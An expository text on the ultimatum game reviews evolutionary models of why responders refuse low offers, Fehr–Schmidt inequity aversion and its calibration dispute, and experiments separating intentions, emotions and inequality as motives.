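In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) reran the model and traced much of the generosity in it to how mutation works. A mutated threshold is drawn at random, so it averages 50% whatever the old one was. If a player demands 10%, nine out of ten mutations raise the demand. When they instead let mutation move offers and thresholds up or down by at most ten percentage points, the averages of both fell significantly, and matching human averages required much weaker selection. At *w* = 1 or more, the averages stayed too low even if every new player mutated.

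Rand and colleagues had also tried small mutations, and reported that offers still exceeded acceptance thresholds and both stayed above zero. The two results are compatible because offers and thresholds can both shrink without changing this pattern. The same bias affects the replicator model of Gale and colleagues, in which confused players are equally likely to choose any strategy.

Weaker selection can bring the averages back up to human levels, but Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that such a match means little. With no selection, offers and thresholds drift over the whole range and average 50%, so some strength of selection will reproduce any human average below that. The simulated populations also differ from human ones in ways that the averages don't show. When selection is weak and mutation is rare, nearly everyone in a simulated population behaves alike at any one time, but their shared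 behaviour changes enormously over time. Human populations vary more internally and differ less from one another. Simulated offers and thresholds also change almost independently, so the average threshold is above the average offer nearly half the time, whereas offers across human societies are related to what responders will accept.

Rand and colleagues anticipated the complaint that weak selection is only drift, and replied that the most common strategy in their simulations is a fair one, so selection must be favouring fairness. Akdeniz and van Veelen counter that if refusing only costs money, lower thresholds should always be more common than higher ones. But in pooled data from eight studies in which people stated their answers in advance, more thresholds were between 25% and 50% than below 25%.

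The formula behind the table above shows how both sides can be right. Averaged over all offers, the part that depends on the threshold is

$$-\left(1+\frac{Nu}{2}\right)q^2$$

which is highest at *q* = 0. When mutation is rare, the most common combination of offer and threshold is one third for both, but the most common threshold overall is still zero. The human data therefore count against the model even though its favoured strategy looks fair.

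Akdeniz and van Veelen also pooled eleven studies in which responders answered actual offers. Responders accepted offers of zero less than half the time and refused a range of low positive offers more often than they accepted them. A money-maximiser that chooses by softmax cannot produce this pattern.

They conclude that no model can explain human refusals if refusing never brings any benefit. The one way round this argument is to assume that confused players tend to choose middling thresholds. But then whatever causes that tendency explains the refusals, and noise alone does not cause it.

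Ichinose and Sayama reach a similar result with a different kind of noise. Each of their 1,000 players inherits an offer and a threshold but varies randomly around both from game to game. This raises offers, because proposers need a safety margin, but leaves thresholds near zero. Thresholds rise only if the pair has a probability of about 0.8 or more of playing again after a refusal. A responder who refuses two coins and has an 80% chance of being offered four next time can expect 3.2 coins, so the responder gains by refusing even without a reputation.

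### Refusal as commitment

Akdeniz and van Veelen prefer to explain refusals by commitment. Each refusal costs the responder money, but a responder whom others know to be committed to refusing low offers gets better ones. Reputation is one way to recognise such responders. Akdeniz and van Veelen also cite evidence that people can predict refusals from facial cues with some success.

In their version of the reputation model, a proposer knows the responder's threshold with a fixed probability. Each player has a usual offer, a threshold and a highest offer they will make to match a known threshold, and all three evolve. Because proposers can match a known threshold, a tough responder can now win a higher offer as well as avoid a lower one. The more often proposers know the threshold, the higher the average threshold becomes. Usual offers rise too, because proposers who do not know the threshold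 are more likely to face someone who will refuse.

Without the cap used by Nowak and colleagues, complete information again lets responders demand nearly everything. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect real offers to stay at or below half because proposers can commit more easily than responders. They argue for this but do not include it in the model.

A larger gap is that the model fixes the quality of information in advance and does not let it evolve in response to bluffing. A responder who would accept any offer benefits from looking tough, and if enough responders bluff, proposers should stop believing the signals. The threshold data are also stronger evidence against noise than for commitment, since other benefits of refusing could produce a similar distribution.

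Experiments can at least show whether people use commitment when it is available. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studies credible commitments made before ultimatum bargaining. Responders used them, but less than theory predicts.

### Do people carry the habit into the laboratory?

The table shows what each model assumes and whether it can explain a refusal in an anonymous one-shot experiment.

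| Model | What helps refusal survive | Population and mutation | Refusal in an anonymous one-shot game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowak and colleagues | Proposers may know which offers a responder has accepted | 100 players, small changes | Needs a carried-over habit |
| Rand and colleagues | Weak selection, with no information about responders | 100 players, random new strategies | Explains it directly, but fits the thresholds badly |
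| Akdeniz and van Veelen | Proposers may know the responder's threshold | 100 players, changes of up to ten points | Needs a disposition that persists when nobody can see it |
| Ichinose and Sayama | Play may continue after a refusal | 1,000 players, small changes | Needs a carried-over habit |

The carried-over-habit argument holds that humans evolved in small groups, where people met repeatedly and knew each other's reputations. Dealings with anonymous strangers were rare, so on this account human psychology responds inappropriately to them in a laboratory. This version traces the habit to natural selection, whereas Osborne and Gale and colleagues trace it to everyday experience.

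Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, reject this account. They argue that if people were misapplying rules suited to repeated interactions, they would behave much the same whether or not they expected to meet again, but people cooperate more with lasting partners. In one experiment, where group members could contribute to a shared fund and punish each other, people contributed 95% of their money when the group stayed together and 60–70% in the one-shot condition.

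This refutes the strong claim that people cannot tell the two situations apart, but they may still notice the difference and adjust too little, since a contribution of 60–70% is far above zero. The evidence also does not directly concern refusals in the ultimatum game. The 100-round experiment by Avrahami and colleagues is more relevant, because many responders stopped refusing only near the end and some never did.

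Fehr and Henrich also point out that people still refuse low offers when the stakes are high, and that they repay kindness and punish unfairness even when the experimenters cannot see individual choices. People are therefore unlikely to be refusing for a real benefit outside the game, but a misfiring habit could still lead them to refuse under the same conditions.

Their comparison with other primates is harder to answer. Many primates live in small groups and deal repeatedly with unrelated members, yet researchers have not observed them making comparable sacrifices to reward or punish others. They also do not start cooperating by mistake when zoos keep them in unnaturally large groups. Repeated contact alone therefore does not explain why humans make these sacrifices. Reputation might, because people can learn from others about deals they did not see, as players do in the model of Nowak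 and colleagues.

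## Adding dislike of inequality to the payoff

A designer can make a program refuse low offers by giving it a payoff under which refusing is sometimes the better choice, without settling how people acquired the habit. Osborne's exercise used one penalty for any gap between what the two players receive. The best-known version uses separate penalties for having less and for having more, because having less than someone else usually bothers people more than having more does.

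Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, write the utility of player *i*, facing player *j*, as

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

Players *i* and *j* receive amounts of money $x_i$ and $x_j$. The penalty with $\alpha_i$ applies only when player *i* has less than player *j*, and the one with $\beta_i$ only when player *i* has more. Fehr and Schmidt call this preference inequity aversion, and for laboratory games between strangers they take an equal split as the fair outcome. They assume that $\beta_i$ is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than $\alpha_i$, and that players are otherwise fully rational.

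α and β determine how many coins a player will give up to reduce inequality. A player who is ahead and gives the other player one coin closes the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile if β is above 0.5. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw a coin away just to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt think implausible. For a player who is behind, paying one coin to destroy some of the other player's money is worthwhile if it destroys at least (1 + α)/α coins, which is two coins when α is 1 and 1.25 coins when α is 4.

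### The acceptance threshold

Let the sum be 1 and the offer *s* be less than half. If the responder accepts, the proposer is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if *s* is at least

$$s'(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

With ten coins and α = 1, the threshold is 3.33 coins. An offer of three is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the responder refuses it, while an offer of four is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

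The threshold rises quickly at first as α increases, then flattens out. It is 20% when α is one third and 30% when α is 0.75, but no value of α brings it to 50%. These responders always accept half or more, because they can remove an advantage only by destroying the whole sum, and with β below 1 their share is worth more to them than removing the advantage.

### Four kinds of responder and three kinds of proposer

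If all responders had the same α, they would all refuse offers below the same threshold and accept offers above it. Human rejection rates instead fall gradually as offers rise. Fehr and Schmidt therefore assume that α varies between people, and they chose the following population shares to fit the results of ultimatum experiments.

| Share of responders | α | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | any positive offer |
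| 30% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 10% | 4 | 44% |

The rejection rate falls in steps as the offer rises. Of these responders, 70% refuse a positive offer below a quarter of the total, 40% refuse one between a quarter and a third, 10% refuse one between a third and four ninths, and nobody refuses anything higher.

Among proposers, 30% have β = 0, 30% have β = 0.25 and 40% have β = 0.6. A proposer knows how common each kind of responder is but not which kind they face. For an offer *s* of up to half, the proposer's utility is (1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*) if the responder accepts and zero if the responder refuses. The expected utility of each offer is therefore the utility from acceptance multiplied by the probability of acceptance.

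| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Value if β = 0 | Value if β = 0.25 | Value if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.120 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.270 |
| 1/3 | 90% | **0.600** | 0.525 | 0.420 |
| 4/9 | 100% | 0.556 | **0.528** | 0.489 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** |

The best offers are therefore one third, four ninths and one half. Their average is 43%, very close to the human average. 40% of proposers offer exactly half. Even the proposer with no interest in fairness offers a third, because a smaller offer is rejected too often.

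The middle type only slightly prefers offering four ninths to offering a third, and small changes to the game can change a choice this close. For example, if the players divide ten whole coins, the thresholds round up to three, four and five. The selfish proposer then offers four coins and the other two types offer five, which raises the average offer to 47%. A designer who copies the published values of α and β needs to recalculate the offers for the units the program uses.

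### Too few refusals

In this population, a deal fails only when a selfish proposer meets one of the most demanding responders, which happens in 30% × 10% = 3% of games. Human responders refuse about 16% of offers, more than five times that rate.

The responders' rejection rate of 70% is if anything too harsh, since *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) reports that people refuse offers below 20% about 40–60% of the time. The shortfall comes mainly from the proposers, who know the rejection curve exactly and never offer less than a third. Some real proposers offer less than that. In the 1999 paper's summary of the experiments, roughly 40% of proposers offer half, 30% offer between 40% and half, and 30% offer less than 40%.

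If the offers in that last group are spread evenly between 25% and 40%, the calibrated responders would refuse about 27% of them, or 8% of all offers. If the range starts at 20% instead, they would refuse about 11% of all offers. Refusals of offers between 40% and 44% could add as many as three percentage points. So the calibrated responders would come fairly close to the human refusal rate if they faced human offers. To reproduce both sides of the game, a designer has to let proposers misjudge what responders will accept, or choose with some error.

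The model accounts well for disadvantageous counteroffers, one of the stranger facts about human bargaining. In the example of the shrinking sum, accepting 30 out of 100 is worth 30 − 40α to the responder, and an equal split of the remaining 40 is worth 20. The 70% of calibrated responders with α above 0.25 therefore prefer the equal split.

The model fits other findings less well. Doubling the sum doubles every utility, so the model predicts that stakes change neither the share offered nor the refusal rate. The prediction for offers is about right, but people refuse somewhat less when more money is at stake. The model also does not explain why responders are stricter when they state their threshold in advance.

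The model's prediction for the dictator game is too extreme. A dictator with β below 0.5 gives nothing and one with β above 0.5 gives half, so 60% of the calibrated population would give nothing and nobody would give an amount in between. In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a penalty that grows faster than the gap between payoffs would produce these intermediate gifts, but would make the formula more complicated.

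They also accept that the model cannot explain how play changes over time. They intend it to describe the stable behaviour that people reach after several rounds, so it does not account for Cooper and Dutcher's finding that experienced responders refuse low offers more often.

### Why competition still produces extreme splits

People readily accept inequality in the market game, where competing proposers raise their offers until the responder gets nearly everything, even though they seem to dislike it strongly in the ultimatum game. Roth and Erev explained this contrast as a result of learning. Fehr and Schmidt show that fixed preferences can explain it too.

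With more than two players, each player compares themselves with every other player, and the model averages the penalties. For example, a game might have nine proposers and one responder, where every proposer has the strongest dislike of inequality in the calibration (α = 4 and β = 0.6) and the best offer so far is 60% of the sum. A proposer who loses earns nothing while the other players share the whole sum, so their utility is −4/9, or about −0.44.

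If that proposer offers 61% instead and wins, they keep 39%. The responder is ahead by 22 points, which lowers the proposer's utility by 4 × 0.22/9 = 0.10. The eight losing proposers are behind by 39 points each, which lowers it by another 0.6 × 8 × 0.39/9 = 0.21. The proposer's utility is now 0.39 − 0.10 − 0.21 = 0.08, much better than −0.44. The same reasoning applies to every offer below the full sum, so proposers keep outbidding each other until they offer all of it.

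The result holds because no proposer can prevent inequality by holding back. If one does, another will win and the split will still be unequal. In the ultimatum game, the responder can make the payoffs equal by refusing, giving up only the small offer.

Competition between responders has a similar effect. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière, one proposer made an offer to five responders, and one of those who accepted received it. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept any offer, and the average offer had fallen to 15%. In the model, a single responder with α = 0 makes it pointless for the others to reject low offers. With the calibrated shares, 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of groups of five include at least one such responder.

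The first of these results depends partly on the rules of the market game. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, points out that the responder may only accept or refuse the highest offer. If responders could choose among all the offers, one who disliked being ahead strongly enough would take an even split, although with ten players this would require β above 0.9, far above any value in the calibration.

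### Caring about one's share of the total

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, proposed a similar model in which people care about their own money and their relative standing. Utility is a function $U_i(x_i, \sigma_i)$, where

$$\sigma_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

is player *i*'s share of all the money paid out. If nobody receives anything, the share counts as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of players. For a given share, more money is never worse. For a given amount of money, utility is highest when the share is exactly 1/*N*.

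A responder offered two coins out of ten can take two coins and a 20% share, or refuse and get no coins but an equal share. The responder refuses if moving from a 20% share to an equal one is worth more to them than two coins.

This model leaves room for an effect of stakes. One simple function that meets its conditions is

$$U_i = x_i - \tfrac{b}{2}\left(\sigma_i - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

With *b* = 50 and amounts in dollars, accepting $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, so the responder refuses. Accepting $20 out of $100 is worth 20 − 2.25 = 17.75, so the responder accepts. The model is right that people accept lower shares when the stakes are higher, but it greatly overstates the effect, since people given ten times the money do not become willing to take almost any share. A gentler function could fit better, but the general model does not specify which one to use.

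The two models also differ near an even split. Ockenfels and Bolton assume that a very small departure from equality barely lowers a player's utility. A proposer who wants more money should therefore always offer slightly less than half, unless enough responders would refuse anything below half. Fehr and Schmidt count this prediction against the model, because half is typically the most common offer. In their own model, the first coin of inequality lowers utility as much as each later one, which leads many proposers to offer exactly half.

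Caring only about money and share leads to a different choice from Fehr–Schmidt utility in a two-player game where a refusal shrinks both players' amounts to 10% of what the proposer suggested, instead of destroying the money. If the responder refuses an offer of two coins out of ten, the responder gets 0.2 and the proposer gets 0.8. The responder's share is 20% either way, so a player who cares only about money and share always accepts. Under the Fehr–Schmidt utility with α = 1, accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4 and refusing is worth 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the responder refuses. Fehr and Schmidt credit Camerer with noticing a problem of this kind.

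With three players there are data. Charness and Rabin asked one player to choose between two allocations.

| | First other player | Second other player | The player who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 575 | 575 | 575 |
| Unequal | 900 | 300 | 600 |

The chooser gets exactly a third of the total in both rows, so Ockenfels and Bolton's model predicts that they will choose the unequal row, which pays them 25 more. Under the Fehr–Schmidt utility, the unequal row is worth 600 − 150(α + β) and the equal row 575, so everyone in the calibration except the purely selfish 30% should choose equality. In the experiment 54% did, which is fewer than the predicted 70% but hard to reconcile with the idea that people look only at their own share.

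Punishment by bystanders supports the same conclusion. In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, a third player who already held a third of the money could pay to punish someone who had shared too little with a penniless partner. About 60% did so. Fehr and Schmidt have an obvious interest in this comparison, but the results favour their assumption that people compare themselves with particular individuals. The two models are much harder to tell apart in the ordinary two-player ultimatum game.

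### Measuring the two dislikes

A responder's refusals reveal α fairly directly. The responder knows exactly what each answer will bring and does not have to guess what anyone else will do. Turning the threshold formula round gives

$$\alpha = \frac{s'}{1-2s'}$$

| Threshold | Implied α |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 2 |
| 45% | 4.5 |
| 49% | 24.5 |

When the threshold is near an even split, a tiny difference in it implies an enormous difference in α. The average α across people can therefore depend heavily on a few very strict responders and on how the experimenter rounds their answers, so comparing thresholds is safer.

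A program with the average α also doesn't behave like the average person. The mean α in the Fehr–Schmidt calibration is 0.85, which implies a rejection threshold of 31%. But the average threshold in the same population is 22%, and 30% of people in it accept any positive offer. A designer has to draw α from a distribution to get a human-looking rejection curve.

Offers reveal much less about β. An offer of half shows only that β is at least 0.5, and only if the proposer did not make it out of caution. A lower offer depends on what the proposer expects responders to accept. In the calibration, the selfish proposer offers a third because only 10% of responders will refuse it. If the same proposer believed that more than one responder in six would refuse, the best offer would be four ninths. An observer who assumed that the proposer's beliefs were correct would then conclude that β was between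 0.235 and 0.5, although the proposer's β was zero.

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, found an extreme case of this problem. So many of their responders would accept only offers close to half that a selfish proposer with correct beliefs should have offered half of the £20. Offers of £6 to £9 would have earned the proposer £9.00 to £9.60 on average, while offering half earned a certain £10. Everyone should therefore have offered half, whatever their β, but only 48% did. The variation in offers had to come from something other than β, such as mistaken beliefs or a taste for risk.

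They measured β with a different game, in which beliefs play no part. A dictator chose between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing, and an equal payment to both. The equal payment ranged from nothing to £20 each. Keeping everything is worth 20 − 20β, so a dictator who is indifferent between that and *x* pounds each has

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{x}{20}$$

Someone who starts to prefer equality at £11 each is indifferent at about £10.50, so their β is about 0.48.

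Blanco and colleagues had 72 students who were not economists make these choices, and dropped 11 whose answers had no single switching point. The remaining 61 are compared here with the original calibration, using ranges instead of single values.

| | Fehr and Schmidt | Blanco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α below 0.4 | 30% | 31% |
| α from 0.4 to 0.92 | 30% | 33% |
| α from 0.92 to 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
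| α of 4.5 or more | 10% | 13% |
| β below 0.235 | 30% | 29% |
| β from 0.235 to 0.5 | 30% | 15% |
| β of 0.5 or more | 40% | 56% |

The figures for α agree well, but those for β differ significantly, with more people willing to give up money when they are ahead. Seven of the 61 also said they would refuse some offers of more than half, which the model rules out, though they could be almost sure they would never receive one.

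Blanco and colleagues also fitted one α and one β to all their subjects' choices, allowing for random error. They obtained 0.91 for α and 0.38 for β, close to the calibration's averages of 0.85 and 0.315. Goeree and Holt had estimated α at 0.86 from seven two-stage bargaining games, but they needed two values of β, 0.66 for proposers and 0.12 for responders. A fixed personal taste should not change with the player's role, so this is another sign that β reflects something besides dislike of being ahead.

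### The same people in four games

Fehr and Schmidt suggested in 1999 that a good test would be to measure how much each person dislikes inequality, using one game, and then predict the same person's choices in others. Blanco and colleagues did this with the ultimatum game, the dictator game and two games of cooperation.

In the public-good game, two players each had £10, and each pound contributed paid 70p to both. Contributing a pound therefore costs the contributor 30p and narrows the gap between the players by at most £1, so anyone with β below 0.3 should contribute nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first and the other responded. Each player got £14 if both cooperated and £10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got £17 and the other player got £7. Defecting after the other player has cooperated therefore gives an adjusted payoff of 17 − 10β, which is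 more than the 14 from cooperating if β is below 0.3.

| Decision | Predicted for the group | Observed | Person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering half in the ultimatum game | At least 33 people | 29 | 18 of the 33 with β above 0.5 did, and 11 of 26 with lower β |
| Contributing nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | Only 7 of the 20 with β below 0.3 did |
| Defecting after the other player cooperates | 20 | 38 | 16 of the 20 with β below 0.3 did, and 22 of the other 41 |
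| Cooperating as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of the 30 with low α did, and 11 of the other 31 |

The model's group-level predictions for the ultimatum offers, the public good and the first move are not significantly wrong. But knowing someone's β hardly helps to predict whether they will offer half or contribute, and knowing their α does not help to predict whether they will cooperate first. β does help to predict how individuals respond to a cooperative first move, but almost twice as many people defect at that point as the model predicts.

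Each person made each decision only once, so the choices were noisy, which weakens any correlation. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because other decisions were clearly related. People who repaid cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also made higher ultimatum offers and contributed more to the public good. A third of the subjects were either cooperative or uncooperative throughout, a consistency that α and β did not capture.

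Blanco and colleagues conclude that people have several motives and that different games bring out different ones. A formula with two terms for dislike of inequality can imitate each motive well enough to fit group totals without describing any individual player.

Blanco and colleagues also found that people with higher thresholds made higher offers, with a correlation of 0.40. They think this may be because people expect others to be like themselves, so those who refuse low offers also expect others to refuse them. A designer who draws artificial players' offers and thresholds independently would not reproduce this correlation.

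### The dispute over the calibration

Shaked's pamphlet attacked how Fehr and Schmidt had argued for their theory. Its main target was the claim that preferences calibrated on the ultimatum game could predict behaviour in other games. Shaked said explicitly that the pamphlet was not an attempt to show the theory false.

One objection is that ultimatum data cannot show how α and β are correlated across people. Responders to low offers reveal their α and proposers reveal something about their β, but the data did not cover the same person in both roles. Fehr and Schmidt need the correlation for a public-good game in which players can pay to punish those who contribute little, because the outcome they predict depends on some players having both a high α and a high β.

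Given the published shares of people with each value of α and β, Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β never exceeds α leaves only one way to pair the values. The 30% with α = 0 must have β = 0, the 30% with α = 0.5 must have β = 0.25, and everyone with a higher α must have β = 0.6. But when Blanco and colleagues tested the assumption, β was larger than α for 23 of the 61 people, and the correlation between the two was −0.03.

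Shaked's more damaging objection concerns the value 0.6. Ultimatum offers of half are compatible with any β from 0.5 upwards, so nothing in the ultimatum data favours 0.6 over 0.55 or 0.9. Two of the predictions depend on it:

- In the public-good game with punishment, each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every player, and the condition for sustained cooperation requires someone with β of at least 0.6. With the chosen value, 61% of groups of four meet the condition, which Fehr and Schmidt called roughly consistent with an experiment in which about 80% of people cooperated fully. With 0.59, no group would meet it.
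- In the game with five competing responders, the extreme outcome also requires the proposer's β to be below 0.83. At 0.6 every proposer qualifies. At 0.84, 40% of proposers would not, and the predicted frequency of the extreme outcome would drop from 83% to 50%.

The two games narrow the acceptable range to between 0.6 and 0.83. The ultimatum data cannot determine the value Fehr and Schmidt used, so a result that depends on that value is not a prediction from those data.

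The remaining comparisons add little support. Any distribution of α and β gives the extreme outcome when proposers compete, so that game does not test the calibration. In public-good games without punishment, the calibrated model predicts that nobody contributes in about 97% of typical groups of four. Across the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of people contributed nothing in the last round. They described the prediction as consistent with the bulk of individual choices, which is fair, but it leaves the choices of about a quarter of people unexplained.

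Shaked also complained that the claims grew over time. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt called their test "rather crude" and said it needed new experiments. In a later survey they wrote that the model gave quantitatively accurate predictions across many games, and in their 2006 chapter they called the predictions "surprisingly accurate", although the calculation had not changed.

Fehr and Schmidt replied in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005), which has the same main title as the pamphlet and is dated one day later. They rejected all of the charges and accused Shaked of logical errors and of grossly misquoting their papers. Shaked continued the argument in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006). Binmore and Shaked then published the criticism in a journal. They used the theory as a case study and asked experimental economists to be more sceptical of sweeping claims based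 on little data. In *On inequity aversion* (2010), Fehr and Schmidt again replied that the criticism had no substance.

Shaked is right about the value of 0.6, as anyone can check from the conditions in the 1999 paper. The objection does not affect the derivation of the threshold, the explanation of why competition overrides a dislike of inequality, or the shares for α. Blanco and colleagues found almost the same α shares in a new sample. A designer can reasonably use them for a responder in the ultimatum game. The shares for β are a weaker guide to how a proposer will behave, and neither set should be expected to apply to a different game without fresh data.

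## Testing whether dislike of inequality is the real motive

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder's utility depends only on how much money each player ends up with. An offer of two coins out of ten should get the same answer whether or not the proposer could have offered five, whether a person or a machine made the offer, and whether or not the responder had expected more. Experimenters can test this by keeping the split fixed and changing something else. If people react only to the inequality, they should refuse just as often.

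The main rival explanation is reciprocity, a willingness to pay to punish unkind intentions or reward kind ones. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) call the role of intentions the most controversial question in modelling fairness preferences.

### The same offer with different alternatives

The best-known test comes from *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, an earlier paper by the same three economists. In each of its four small games, the proposer could keep eight points and offer two. Only the proposer's other option changed from game to game.

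In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) had 111 students in Zurich imagine that someone was dividing ten Swiss francs with them and rate the kindness of each split from −100 to +100, with no money at stake. The table shows the students' ratings of a two-franc offer beside the refusal rates from the four games.

| Proposer's alternative | Responders who refused two | Kindness rating of two |
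|---|---|---|
| Offer five | 44% | −71 |
| Offer eight | 27% | −48 |
| None | 18% | −32 |
| Offer zero | 9% | −9 |

The questionnaire's options differed slightly in two rows. In the top row the imagined proposer could also offer eight, and in the bottom row every alternative was a smaller offer. Even so, the four situations rank in the same order in both columns.

In all four games, a responder who cares only about the final amounts faces the same choice between accepting two points while the proposer gets eight and refusing so that both get nothing. Yet refusals were about five times as common when the proposer had turned down an even split as when the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing. This is strong evidence that the formula does not fully explain the motive.

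When the proposer's only alternative is to offer eight, they are partly excused, because being kinder would have meant taking the small share themselves. Falk and Fischbacher use the same reasoning to explain why second players accept a very unequal split in the best-shot game, where the first player also could not offer anything close to equality. Roth and Erev explained this behaviour by learning. The two explanations are compatible, since the first concerns how people judge the split and the second concerns how quickly they change their play.

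Intentions explain only some refusals. When the proposer had no choice, responders could infer nothing about intentions from the offer, yet 18% still refused it. Some people evidently dislike the outcome itself enough to give up two points to avoid it.

### Offers that no proposer chose

Another way to remove intentions is to let chance set the offer. In 1995, Blount compared randomly drawn offers with offers from a proposer who stood to gain from a low one. Falk and Fischbacher report that responders accepted a given offer much more often when it was random, but some still refused extremely low random offers. They cite similar results from other games, in which people rewarded and punished random moves, but less strongly than deliberate ones.

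In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) compared how people respond to offers from humans and from a computer. Each of 19 participants answered ten offers that supposedly came from ten different people and ten identical offers from a computer. Every offer divided $10, and half were even splits. When the offers came from people, participants refused about half of the $2 offers and about 60% of the $1 offers. They refused the same offers from a computer significantly less often.

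This comparison is weaker evidence against inequity aversion than it looks, because a computer cannot spend the $8 it keeps, so the responder may have nobody to envy. Someone who disliked only inequality between people would also refuse less often against a machine. Random offers are a better test when another person receives the rest of the money, because the inequality is then the same as in the ordinary game.

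The result still matters for comparing artificial players with people, because human responders who think they are facing a program may accept offers they would refuse from a person. A researcher who collects human data for a model therefore has to report what the participants believed about their opponent.

### What brain imaging adds

Sanfey and colleagues also scanned the participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood flow and oxygen. The anterior insula, a region that is often active during disgust, anger and pain, responded more to low offers from people than to fair ones. It also responded more to offers of $1 than of $2, and more to low offers from people than to the same offers from a computer.

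Participants with stronger insula responses also refused more low offers, with a correlation of 0.45 for the right insula and 0.39 for the left. Activity also rose in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region linked to keeping a goal in mind. Sanfey and colleagues suggest that the insula represents the wish to resist unfairness and the prefrontal region represents the competing goal of earning money.

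The evidence for this competition is weak. With 19 participants, a few unusual people can change a correlation considerably, and even the larger correlation accounts for only about 20% of the variation in refusals. Sanfey and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Doubling their p-values to allow for either direction puts all four tests linking brain activity to refusal at or above the usual limit of 0.05. Activity in the prefrontal region had almost no correlation with how often people accepted (0.04).

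Insula activity does not identify an emotion, because the region also responds to hunger, thirst and general bodily arousal. Even a perfect measure of anger would not show whether the responder was angry about the inequality or the proposer's intentions.

The experiment also relied on deception, since the offers attributed to people came from a fixed list the researchers had prepared. Participants gave no sign of suspicion afterwards, and they refused low offers about as often as people do in experiments without deception, so the deception probably had little effect on the main comparison.

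### Refusing without hurting the proposer

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer keeps their share. Refusing therefore increases the inequality. If the proposer offers two coins and keeps eight, the difference between accepting and refusing under the Fehr–Schmidt formula is

$$(2-6\alpha) - (0-8\alpha) = 2 + 2\alpha$$

This is positive for every α and grows as the responder's dislike of being behind increases. A responder who wants to punish the proposer has no reason to refuse either, because refusing doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff. Inequity aversion and reciprocity therefore both predict that everyone will accept. If people refuse because anger overrides their judgement, they should refuse about as often as in the ordinary game.

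Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, tested this with 156 students in Utrecht. Each student played 24 rounds of each game, changing partners between rounds. The proposer chose between an even split and an offer of 20% without knowing which game they were playing, so the mix of offers could not differ between the games. Proposers learned only their total earnings at the end, so responders could not use a refusal to send a message or build a reputation during the experiment.

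Responders refused 33.3% of low offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger about low offers in the impunity game. This is difficult to explain if anger directly causes refusals. Anger about low offers in the impunity game averaged only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, and this was the highest average for anger in the study.

Physiological measurements also gave little support to the idea that anger drives refusals. Four responders in each of the ten sessions wore electrodes on their scalp and face. Low offers made them frown very slightly more, but frowning did not predict refusal. Among responders who tended to value other people's payoffs, refusal was predicted by a brain signal that appears about a quarter of a second after the offer. Buskens and colleagues interpret this signal as a reaction to an offer that violates expectations,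 but this is uncertain because the signal predicted more refusals at one electrode and fewer at another. Participants also received only about 20 low offers each, and some received fewer than others, which limited the analysis of brain activity.

Other researchers have found far more refusals in the impunity game. In 2009, Yamagishi and colleagues reported that about 40% of participants refused unfair offers. According to *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012), people in that study refused even when they could not communicate with the proposer. Buskens and colleagues argue that the earlier procedures, which fixed the number of unfair offers or showed responders only unfair ones, may have made participants doubt that the proposer was real. But their own responders switched between the two games several times, which may have drawn attention to the difference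 and encouraged them to treat the games differently.

The true rate is therefore uncertain, but a rate near 40% would mean that many people refuse for a reason neither theory includes. They may want to express disapproval, if only to themselves, or to avoid feeling that they have accepted an insult. A program trained on inequality or reciprocity payoffs would accept every positive offer in this game, except when it was exploring or made an error.

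### Are people who refuse also generous?

Some theorists attribute both punishment and generosity to a single preference for fairness. On this view, often called strong reciprocity, people who refuse low offers should also tend to share money and repay trust.

Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, had the same people play the ultimatum game, the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. Participants' tendency to reject unfair offers did not correlate with their prosocial behaviour in the other games, including how much they returned to someone who had trusted them. Their answers to questions after the experiment suggested that people reject unfair offers so as not to accept an inferior status.

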